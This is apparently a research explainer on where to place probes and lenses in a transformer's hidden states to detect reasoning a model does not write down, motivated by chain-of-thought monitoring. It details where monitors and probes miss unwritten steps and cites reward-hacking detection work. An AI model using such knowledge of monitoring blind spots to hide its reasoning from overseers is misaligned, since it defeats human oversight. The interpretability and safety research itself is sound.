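# Where to place probes to detect reasoning a language model does not write down

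## Unwritten reasoning and what a probe reads

Unwritten reasoning, also called latent reasoning, consists of the steps a language model computes internally but does not include in its output. The reasoning it writes out before its answer is called the chain of thought. Researchers look for unwritten steps with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a chosen property from a model's internal states. A model has many internal states and a probe covers only one at a time, so much of the difficulty is in choosing which state to probe.

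A model asked "What is the capital of the country where Toronto lies?" might reply only "Ottawa". The answer seems to take two facts, that Toronto is in Canada and that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the unstated link between the facts, here Canada, the bridge entity. The model may have worked out the country and then recalled its capital, or it may have gone straight from Toronto to Ottawa because the two names appear together so often in its training text. A reader cannot tell which from the reply. This matters little for a geography question, but it matters more if the unstated link is that the file a model is editing belongs to the system that monitors it.

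### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We can turn the question into a sentence for the model to complete: "The capital of the country where Toronto lies is". If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the sentence has nine tokens, with "Toronto" at position 7 and "is" at position 9.

The model converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. The sequence of these vectors at a position, from the bottom of the stack to the top, is the residual stream. If h(i, l) stands for the hidden state at position i after layer l, then, leaving out some scaling,

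h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l).

The term a(i, l) comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and m(i, l) comes from a small network that works on position i alone. Each layer adds both terms to the existing hidden state. Nine tokens and 60 layers give 540 hidden states, not counting the parts inside each layer.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at "Toronto" can draw on positions 1 to 7 but not on "lies" or "is". The state at "country", position 5, cannot contain Canada except by chance, because "Toronto" comes later.

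The model predicts each next word from the final token, which is the last token before the prediction. The output layer uses the top hidden state at that position to score every word in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next word from those scores. In the example, "Ottawa" comes from the state at "is", so the information that determines the answer has to reach that position by the last layer. Once the model has written "Ottawa", that word becomes position 10 and the final token for the next prediction, and the same happens with each token the model generates.

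### Why oversight leans on written steps

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this approach in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They used GPT-4o to read the chains of thought of o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, during coding tasks and look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

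*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also gives a structural argument that any long enough chain of serial steps in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, must pass through the chain of thought at some point. Within one pass through the model, information moves only up the layers and forward along the text. A value completed at layer 50 of 60 can feed layers 51 to 60, at its own position or later ones, but no lower layer. This limits the number of steps that can depend on one another, however long the prompt. Writing a token gets round the limit because the token is fed back in at the bottom layer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down the working of a hard maths problem.

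This gives monitors two things to rely on: a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, and the tendency it may have to do so on easier ones. The tendency is much weaker support, because a change in training can remove it. The Toronto question is one of the easier tasks, since a model can combine two facts within one pass. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that when a model has no need to think out loud, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety, because the harmful part of the reasoning may have happened in the hidden states. They also leave open whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning.

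So the argument depends on how much a model can do before it writes anything. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explicitly requires a safety case that relies on reading chains of thought to include evidence that the model could not cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, chose two-hop questions as a test case for much the same reason. Chaining two facts is so basic that if models could not do it silently, they would have to write out their reasoning for many complex tasks.

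The limit on how much a model can reason without writing it down may also be rising. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covers reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses "recurrent depth". A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. It has developed a way to measure "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the longest chain of computing steps, each depending on the one before, that never passes through readable text.

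OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests in which a monitor must infer what the model did. Monitors that saw the chain of thought still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. But they did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains that often left out the evidence the monitors needed, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. OpenAI attributes this to Astra having both less tendency and less need to verbalise its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and probes are an obvious candidate.

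### How much models do without writing

Astra can chain several facts without writing down any steps. In one series of trials, the prompt told the model to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens. In the shortest version of one question, the model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace Belgrade with the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, then the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, then Ulm with the city where Einstein was born.

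| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The samples are small, with 20 or 50 attempts per question, and the questions are whimsical. But in the last row, adding Einstein's birthplace, a well-known fact, lowered Astra's score by about 40 points, which suggests that the obstacle was the length of the chain rather than a gap in knowledge. Astra handles chains of ten without error when the prompt contains every link and the model only has to look each one up.

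Other measurements also show a large jump from Sol to Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the system card, estimated that without a chain of thought, Astra solves half of competition maths problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra may have met some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of tasks and puts Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. That range is uncertain because Astra solved so many of the tasks that the researchers added ten imaginary, longer benchmarks and assumed it would fail them all. Without those, the central estimate was two and a half hours. The same group, using data up to April 2026, had forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

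For models from before Astra, the most careful measurements of chained facts come from a test Ryan Greenblatt designed so that guessing and memorised associations would be unlikely to work. Every question begins with a fact whose value is a number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. That number then identifies a second, unrelated fact, such as the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that numerical position, or the winner of a prize in that year of the twentieth century. A third hop may ask for the state's motto or the winner's birthday. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The bridge is 86 and the answer is radon. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would score below 5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts, so missing knowledge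 was not the obstacle. It got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could write out its reasoning.

Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini and Opus 4 reached these scores with the help of filler tokens, which are meaningless text added after the question that lets a model do more computation before answering. Without filler tokens, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning also can't be turned off, so the test relied on a workaround, and there is a small chance that Gemini used reasoning for some answers that the interface did not return.

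Smaller models are less reliable at unwritten reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports results for 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for a birth year. Guessing scores 33.3%. The best models scored about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Models can also fail to combine facts they know. *Omanic* (2026) found that when models had correctly answered every component of a multi-hop question, their direct answers to the full question were right only about 60% of the time.

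This spread makes it harder to decide where to place probes, because probing requires access to hidden states. Outside researchers can get these from models with downloadable weights, but not through Astra's public interface. A probe may fail to find a bridge entity in a small open model only because the model cannot do the task.

### Reading a hidden state

To train a probe for the Toronto example, a researcher runs many sentences that mention cities through the model, saves the hidden state at each city's name after, say, layer 20, and labels each state with the city's country. A simple probe then learns a set of weights w and an offset b for each country, computes the score w · h + b from the hidden state h, and picks the country with the highest score. If the probe correctly labels cities that were not in its training set, the country is *readable* at that position and layer. This result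 doesn't show whether the country is also readable at layer 40 or at the word "is".

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the words that score highest. For the state at "is", it might list nothing sensible at layer 15, "Canada" near the top at layer 30, and "Ottawa" at layer 45. That would be good evidence of an intermediate step. But the lens finds a value only where the model stores it in roughly the form it uses for output, and a model can store Canada in some other form.

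Both methods show what is present. Activation patching tests what affects the output. The researcher replaces all or part of a hidden state with the corresponding piece from another run and checks whether the output changes. For example, the researcher can run the same sentence with "Kyoto" in place of "Toronto", save the state at the city's name after layer 20, and insert it at the same place in the Toronto run. If the model now answers "Tokyo", something in that state determines the answer. It may not be the country, because the inserted state also carries the identity of the city. Separating the two requires a narrower replacement. A value counts as *used* at a site if changing that value there changes the output.

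A badly placed probe can miss a step that the model holds elsewhere. A probe on "is" at layer 55 may find only the answer, Ottawa, because the model used the intermediate step, Canada, many layers earlier or at another word. An overseer who checks only that word and layer will conclude that the model took no intermediate step.

The opposite error is to read a value that the model does not use. Many models may well represent a city's country whenever the city's name appears, whatever the question. If such a model is given "Toronto has more inhabitants than", a probe could still report Canada, although the country has little to do with how the sentence continues. The same can happen when the question does require the bridge entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), summarising earlier studies of models' internals, notes that even when a model retrieves the bridge entity correctly,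 its higher layers often fail to use it. A probe would then report a correct intermediate step even though the model produced its answer another way.

### Three cases

Where to place a probe and how to interpret a negative result depend on how the model reached its answer. There are three cases.

When the step happens at an earlier token, the model forms the bridge, Canada, at "Toronto" by some middle layer. Attention then carries the country forward to the final token, "is". Alternatively, the model may recall the capital at "Toronto" and carry only that forward, in which case Canada never appears at the final token.

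When the model works out the country only at the final token, "is", a probe cannot read the country from the state at "Toronto". At "is", the model combines the city with the request for a capital, forms Canada in some band of layers, and produces Ottawa in higher layers. The probe therefore has to read the right layers at that one position. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the order of hops matches the order of layers, so the definition here does not assume that the first fact always sits in lower layers than the second.

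In the remaining case, the answer has no detectable intermediate step. The model maps Toronto directly to Ottawa, and no method can find a separate value for Canada. A model that uses such a shortcut can pass a test of two-hop reasoning that checks only answers. A probe that finds nothing does not show that the model skipped the step, because the model may have represented Canada at a position, at a layer or in a form that nobody checked.

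## Which positions and layers can hold an intermediate step

A transformer computes its hidden states in a fixed order, which limits where the intermediate step, Canada, can appear. We can therefore rule out some of the unchecked sites without training a probe.

### The update rule

Let h(i, 0) be the embedding of token i, the vector the model looks up before the first layer. Each layer adds two terms to the state below it: a(i, l) from attention and m(i, l) from the small network, or MLP. With small changes of notation, DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give the two terms as:

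a(i, l) = Attention( h(1, l − 1), …, h(i, l − 1) )

m(i, l) = MLP( h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) )

Only attention moves information between positions, and it takes its input from the layer below, at position i or earlier. In short, for some function F that differs from layer to layer,

h(i, l) = F( h(1, l − 1), …, h(i, l − 1) ).

The rule against attending to later tokens applies only to models that generate text one token at a time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls this rule future masking and contrasts these models with encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. In an encoder, the state at "country" could hold Canada even though "Toronto" comes later.

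### Nothing forms before its last input

Because the rule applies at every layer, h(i, l) depends only on tokens 1 to i. If two prompts share their first nine tokens, their states at those nine positions are identical in every layer. So if a value depends on several inputs, the model can't compute it before the position of the last one.

That position depends on word order. The sentence "The capital of the country where the city of Toronto is located is" has 13 tokens if each word is one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used small transformers and invented facts, and its two-hop prompts have only three tokens each: an entity, the first relation and the second. An English equivalent would be "Toronto, country, capital", with "Ottawa" as the next word.

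| Layout | Position | Token | Can the model single out the bridge here? | Can it single out the answer here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1–9 | The capital of the country where the city of | No | No |
| Sentence | 10 | Toronto | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence | 11–12 | is located | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence | 13 | is (final token) | Yes | Yes, and it must by the top layer |
| Synthetic | 1 | entity | No, the first relation is still to come | No |
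| Synthetic | 2 | first relation | Yes | No, the second relation is still to come |
| Synthetic | 3 | second relation (final token) | Yes | Yes, and it must by the top layer |

In the sentence, the request comes before the city. All the information required for both hops is available by position 10, so the model can take them there or at any of the next three positions. In the synthetic layout, the request comes last, so the model can take the second hop only at the final token. English sentences can also put the city first. In "Toronto is in a country whose capital is", nothing before position 7 shows that the question is about a capital, so a probe at "Toronto" could detect the answer in the first sentence but not in this one.

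Many names span several tokens. "San" could begin "San Francisco" or "San Salvador", so the earliest position that can hold the country is usually the last token of the name.

The "No" entries apply to values such as Canada, and a model can still do useful work at those positions. Before it reads "Toronto", it could combine "capital of" and "country where" into one function that maps a city to its country's capital. *Layer-Order Inversion* writes a chain of facts as a composition of functions, r₂(r₁(e)), and treats it as an open question whether models apply r₁ and r₂ separately or encode the combined function directly. If the model has the combined function ready when it reads the city, it may never represent Canada anywhere.

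Positions before the last input also make a good control. A probe for Canada at position 5 should do no better than a guess based on the wording. If it does better on new prompts, the data has a leak, perhaps because the questions about Canadian cities are phrased slightly differently.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, used prompts of the form "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", with up to four relations. They left the positions before the name out of their probing results because those positions cannot contain any of the bridge entities. The bridge entities could have appeared at the name or any later token, but only the last token before the answer consistently held all of them. Ruling out the positions before the name therefore narrows the search, but it doesn't predict where a step will appear in a particular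 model.

The mask also measurably reduces the model's own accuracy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven models each prompt twice in a row, so that every word in the second copy could draw on the whole of the first. With reasoning off, this significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly reduced it in none. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as expected, since the mask prevents the options from drawing on a question that follows them. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the extra positions alone don't explain the gain. Repeating the prompt also creates new places to probe, since the second "country" can hold Canada although the first cannot. Reasoning models often learn to restate the user's request, which has the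 same effect.

### Late formation leaves fewer layers

A value computed in one layer can feed only higher layers, so a bridge that is complete at position 10 after layer l can reach position 13 in layer l + 1 at the earliest. In an 80-layer model, the next hop has 60 layers left if the bridge forms by layer 20, but only 10 if it forms by layer 70.

*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) noted that each update to a stored value pushes it one layer higher, until no layers remain. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a model that Fred took his fishing pole and drove to the bank, and later asks whether he is likely to find an ATM there. The model resolves "bank" to a river bank only in deep layers at that word. Shallow layers at later words cannot access that result and may use the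 usual association between banks and ATMs instead.

Even if layers remain after the intermediate step, the model can fail when those layers lack the knowledge needed for the second hop. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) inserted hidden states from later layers into earlier ones, which gave the model another chance at the second hop. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one insertion produced the correct answer. Any single insertion, applied to every question, might correct fewer. The result still suggests that many failures happen because the model computes the intermediate step in too late a layer.

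For chains of k facts, Yao and colleagues prove that depth must eventually grow with k. They imagine that Alice knows the relations and Bob knows only the name at the end of the question. Since the name comes last, Alice can compute every state before it without hearing from Bob. Bob needs only what attention brings from Alice's positions to the last four tokens. With L layers, H attention heads per layer, d numbers in each state and p bits per number, that is at most 4LpdH bits. These bits have to distinguish all the functions that k relations can form together, and for some sets of relations the number of such functions grows exponentially with k. This gives

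L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The proof assumes that the name doesn't affect where the model attends, and its bound is very loose. For the smallest GPT-2 model, with d = 768, H = 12 and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula places no real restriction on a four-hop question. The bound shows a worst-case trend but doesn't help in choosing a layer.

A model may also not need a separate layer for every step. It could combine four relations in pairs and then combine the two results, which takes two rounds instead of four. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that, for some problems with n steps, there is a network that needs only a number of layers proportional to log n, but the proof doesn't show that training would find it. They also note that trained models sometimes collapse a series of updates into one function of the inputs. The depth argument therefore applies only to steps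 that depend on one another, and it can't show that a model takes such steps.

The update rule also needs care when a probe finds values in a surprising order, such as the answer at layer 30 and the bridge only at layer 50. This order is consistent with the rule, because the model may have formed the bridge at another position by layer 25, used it there, and copied it to the probed position much later. The rule does exclude the possibility that the copy at layer 50 produced the answer at layer 30.

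Extra text gives a model more places to hold an intermediate step but hardly any more serial depth. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on the opaque serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, counted in elementary operations. For the 27-billion-parameter model and a text of T tokens, the bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T. It rises by 3%, to 11,662, when the text grows from one token to the maximum length. Redwood Research finds that opaque serial depth closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models generally.

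In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped model, each pass counts as further layers and the rule still holds. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes an exception. A model normally stores the data that later tokens will attend to in a separate slot for each layer or loop. If a model with ten loops has only five slots, loop 6 overwrites the slot of loop 1, and loop 1 at the next token can then read what loop 6 produced at the previous one. Information can therefore pass from a later loop to an earlier one as the text advances, so a step that forms late can still have layers left to use it. The mask still applies, so Canada still can't appear before "Toronto".

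### What has to reach the final token

"Ottawa" must be recoverable from the top layer's state at the final token, because that state is the output layer's only input. Canada does not have to be recoverable there, since the model may have used it only at the "Toronto" token, or used it at the final token in layer 40 and overwritten it in later layers.

The final-layer states at all earlier positions can't affect the next word, because no later layer uses them. A probe at "Toronto" after layer 80 of 80 might decode Canada perfectly, but that copy of Canada plays no part in the answer.

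In the middle layers, probing only the final token is not enough. After layer 40, the next word depends on all 13 states, because attention in layers 41 to 80 can still copy information from any of them. A probe at position 13 after layer 40 might find no trace of the country because it is represented at position 10 and is not copied to position 13 until layer 45. A negative result at the final token therefore needs support from probes at every layer up to the top, or from probes at the earlier positions as well. Even probing the final token at every layer would miss the country if the model worked out the capital at an earlier position and copied only the capital to the final token.

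A model can also hold the information at words unrelated to it. DeLise and Cromelin gave models a secret code followed by filler about trees, roads and weather, and let them keep stored data for only the latest 512 positions. After the data stored at the code itself had been dropped, the models had to choose the code from four options. Meta's Muse Glimmer chose correctly in 100% of trials and Mistral 7B in 97%, while the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, managed 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The successful models must have recovered the code from states at later, unrelated words.

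### Information that was there from the start

A probe that reads all 13 states after layer 40 might find Canada even if the model hasn't inferred it, because a probe with enough capacity and training examples can learn to get from "Toronto" to Canada itself. The 13 states determine everything the model does from there on, but so do the 13 input embeddings, and at that stage the model hasn't done any reasoning.

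Information theory makes this exact. Let I(C; X) be the mutual information between the country C and the text X, meaning how much one reveals about the other. For any function f,

I(C; f(X)) ≤ I(C; X).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied the data processing inequality to probes. Processing a text can lose information about it but can't add any. Transformers lose essentially none. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, under standard training assumptions, different prompts almost surely produce different states at the final token. They also recovered exact prompts from the hidden states of a single layer. Their method moves from left to right, trying vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. This works because each state depends only on the tokens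 so far.

Every position is the final token of the text up to that point. So in the strict sense of information, the top state at every position from "Toronto" onward contains the whole text so far, and therefore the country. That a state "contains" Canada in this sense doesn't show what the model did. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) addresses this by measuring how easily a probe can extract a property from limited data. A layer can change the format of the information, turning a city's name into a direction in the vector that a simple probe or a later layer can pick out directly.

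However, even a simple probe may only be detecting information in the input. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a tiny looped model on a task with a reward leak, a flaw visible in the input that the model could exploit. Probes at every loop separated the cases perfectly, but so did probes on the input embedding, so the result was not evidence that monitoring the loops helps. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) found the same problem with probes for implied harm in instructions to robots. When the search for the best layer included every layer, it selected the input end of the network, where the probes matched a baseline based only on which words were present.

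That study then excluded the first quarter of the layers. This is sensible but doesn't fully solve the problem, because each layer adds to the vector from the layer below, so the original embedding can persist into much later layers. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a better check. It measures how much a hidden state improves the predictions of a probe that already has a baseline, such as the word embeddings. If the embedding of "Toronto" already reveals the country, adding the hidden state at layer 20 has to improve on that prediction before we can credit the layers in between.

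Even when a probe can easily read a value at some position, the model may not use it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find the digit at place D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method computes B to the power D, divides N by it, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by B. At the token for D, linear probes recovered the power perfectly and the quotient almost perfectly, but they did nearly as well on some of these values in untrained networks with random weights. Replacing what the output positions read from that token with data from a prompt that differed only in N or only in B never changed the answer. When only D differed, the answer switched to the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. This suggests that the output positions took only D from that token, even though probes could read the quotient there.

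### Counting the sites

An 80-layer model has 80 × 2,000 = 160,000 hidden states for a 2,000-token text. This count excludes the embeddings and the points inside each layer, between attention and the MLP, where a researcher could also attach a probe. If each state has 8,192 two-byte numbers, saving them all takes about 2.6 gigabytes for this one text.

False alarms are a bigger problem than storage. If no state holds the value and each probe has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a search of all 160,000 sites will produce 1,600 false alarms on average. If the last word that the step needs is at position 1,500, the search can skip the first 1,499 positions, because the causal mask blocks them from using that word. That leaves 501 × 80 = 40,080 sites and about 400 expected false alarms, which is still far too many to accept a single hit without testing it on new prompts.

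If the model wrote the last 500 of the 2,000 tokens, it predicted the first of them at the last token of the prompt and each later one at the token before it. These 500 positions have 40,000 hidden states in total, and an unwritten step could occur during any of the predictions.

The earlier states don't change as the text grows. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data a model stores about earlier tokens contains nothing it couldn't recompute from the text. A researcher with the weights and the finished text can therefore recover all the states in one pass, apart from small rounding differences. Because the states don't change, a value formed at token 1,600 remains available to higher layers at token 1,900, even if the model never writes it down. A monitor that reads every generated token as it appears will cover the position where that value formed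 if it reads the right layers, but it will miss steps the model completed while reading the prompt. A monitor that reads only the last token before the answer covers at most 80 of the 160,000 states.

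## Choosing a method for reading hidden states

Even at the right position and layer, the method used to read a hidden state affects what a researcher finds. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example in which models had to think of a sport without naming it. One model wrote of "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere". For one hidden state in layer 42, the logit lens listed only fragments of punctuation, with probabilities around 0.001. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. A researcher using only the logit lens would have found no sign of the sport in this state.

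### Trained linear probes

A linear probe chooses among values that the researcher lists in advance. The softmax function turns its scores, w_k · h + b_k for each value k, into probabilities:

P(k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_m exp(w_m · h + b_m)

Training adjusts the probe's weights to give the correct labels high probabilities. Each layer needs its own probe, because layers can store the same value in different ways. If each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, a probe for 50 countries has about 410,000 weights. That is enough to fit a few thousand training sentences even if the states don't encode the country, so only the probe's accuracy on cities it wasn't trained on counts.

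A simpler version uses a difference of averages. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, built such probes for the unstated links in two-hop questions. For each link, they averaged the states from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all links:

w_k = μ_k − μ

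The prompts used different hints for each link and different questions about it. If every example about Canada had asked for the capital, the probe might have learned to detect Ottawa instead of Canada. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Jacobian lens, similarly warns that a direction found by contrasting examples may mix the target with other differences between the examples.

Linear probes can find values that a model doesn't store in a word-like form. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a probe for verb tense responded strongly to past-tense sentences, while the Jacobian lens ranked the word "past" low. But a probe can only return the values it was trained to recognize. A probe trained on countries will assign a country even to a hidden state from a cake recipe, unless its training data included examples labelled "none". To train a probe, an auditor therefore needs some idea of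 what the hidden step might be.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

If W is the model's output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it, the logit lens readout is

softmax(W norm(h)).

This assumes that the remaining layers add nothing, which is reasonable near the top of the model. Lower down, the model stores information in coordinates that later layers change, so the output matrix does not fit them. *J-Space* applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers it examined, the lens listed continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

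*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Before interpreting an empty result, a researcher should therefore check that the lens can find values known to be present in that model.

The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

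softmax(W norm(A_l h + b_l))

Training the tuned lens fits the matrix A_l and the vector b_l to reproduce the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This is the wrong goal for finding intermediate steps, because a correction can score well by skipping them and predicting the answer directly. On a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to get from Mars to "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens listed "red" from 38% of the way up the model, well before the other lenses did. In the early layers, nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from b_l, which does not depend on the hidden state.

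### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, uses a language model to describe the hidden state in words. The researcher writes a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Kyoto: a city in Japan. Mozart: an Austrian composer. x:". They then run this prompt, replace the state at x in some layer m with the state under study, and let the model continue:

h′(x, m) ← h(i, l)

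If the continuation is "a city in Canada", the model could get the country from that state. The method needs no training and can produce descriptions several words long. When the state is inserted at the top layer (m) and the final token (x), only the output layer remains to run, so the method reduces to the logit lens.

Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a second run of the model at layer m. The layers above m translate the state into words, but they can also do new reasoning. For example, the state at "Toronto" after layer 1 contains little more than the name, but the model may still write "a city in Canada" because it can recall the country during the second run. A Patchscopes result therefore can't show whether the state already contained the country or the model inferred it while describing the state.

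The model may also fail to interpret the inserted vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that an untrained copy of a model wrote nonsense when a hidden state from a much later layer was inserted in place of a token's embedding. The result also depended on the length to which the vector was scaled.

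Fine-tuning a model to answer questions about hidden states works substantially better. Researchers call the fine-tuned model an activation oracle. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles confidently made up explanations. The question also gives clues about what a plausible answer would look like.

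### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the logit lens's assumption with a measurement. If a researcher changes the state h(i, l) slightly, the top-layer state at the same position, and at every later one, changes too. For a small enough change the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives the change in one number of the top state per unit of change in one number of the lower state. With L as the top layer, the lens averages these matrices over many prompts, over all positions i, and over all positions j from i onward:

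J_l = E[ ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, l) ], with j ≥ i

This gives a single matrix per layer. The readout is

softmax(W norm(J_l h)).

If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

The Toronto example shows why the average has to cover many contexts. Strengthening Canada in the hidden state makes "Ottawa" more likely if the prompt asks for a capital, and "English" or "French" more likely if it asks for a language. The Jacobian for any one prompt mixes such effects with the model's general tendency to say "Canada" when its hidden state represents Canada. Averaging across unrelated texts largely removes the prompt-specific effects and leaves the general tendency. *U-Space* (2026) gives the same reason for averaging, which is that the resulting direction should reflect a disposition to say the word rather than the word's role in one prompt.

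Later positions matter because a model often stores information well before it uses it. In "The capital of the country where Toronto lies is", Canada has almost no bearing on the word after "Toronto", which is "lies". A lens that measured only effects on the next word would give Canada little weight at "Toronto", even if the model used it two words later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens as a first-order estimate of the model's expected later outputs.

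Fitting the lens takes unlabelled text and some computing time. Each sequence of text requires one backward pass for every number in the hidden state. A backward pass computes derivatives from the top of the model down. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but 10 were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in their tests. For a model with 8,192 numbers per state, 10 sequences mean about 82,000 backward passes, which a computer can run in batches. Reading a state then takes a single matrix product. The Hugging Face repository *jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for specific models, so some users can skip the fitting.

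The lens can also act as a probe that needs no labeled data. The matrix W J_l has one row for each vocabulary token, and the dot product of the "Canada" row with a hidden state scores how strongly Canada is present.

Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate, and the Jacobian lens found the intermediate most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and larger on tasks such as arithmetic with several operations. The researchers had an easier search than an auditor would, because they knew the word they were looking for, chose the position, and counted a hit at any layer.

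The choice of rank cut-off can also create part of the difference between lenses. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched Minerva-7B for answers that were present internally but missing from the output, counting only words that a lens ranked in the top ten. The Jacobian lens found 25 cases and the logit lens found 21. In the other four, the correct word ranked 8th or 9th under the Jacobian lens and 17th to 21st under the logit lens.

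### Where the Jacobian lens falls short

The lens has one direction per token, so it can't directly identify a concept whose name spans several tokens. When the unstated link was photosynthesis, its best result was the fragment "phot". Success fell sharply as the names of the links got longer, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help.

Gurnee and colleagues' partial remedy is the template lens. Claude writes passages that each lead up to a chosen word without containing it. The researchers average the hidden states at the ends of the passages to get μ_w, subtract the average μ for all words, and correct for directions in which states vary a lot anyway:

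t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The template lens worked about equally well for links of one to four tokens. But the method needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word, the researcher has to choose the words in advance, and the readout sometimes skips to the answer, as it does with the tuned lens.

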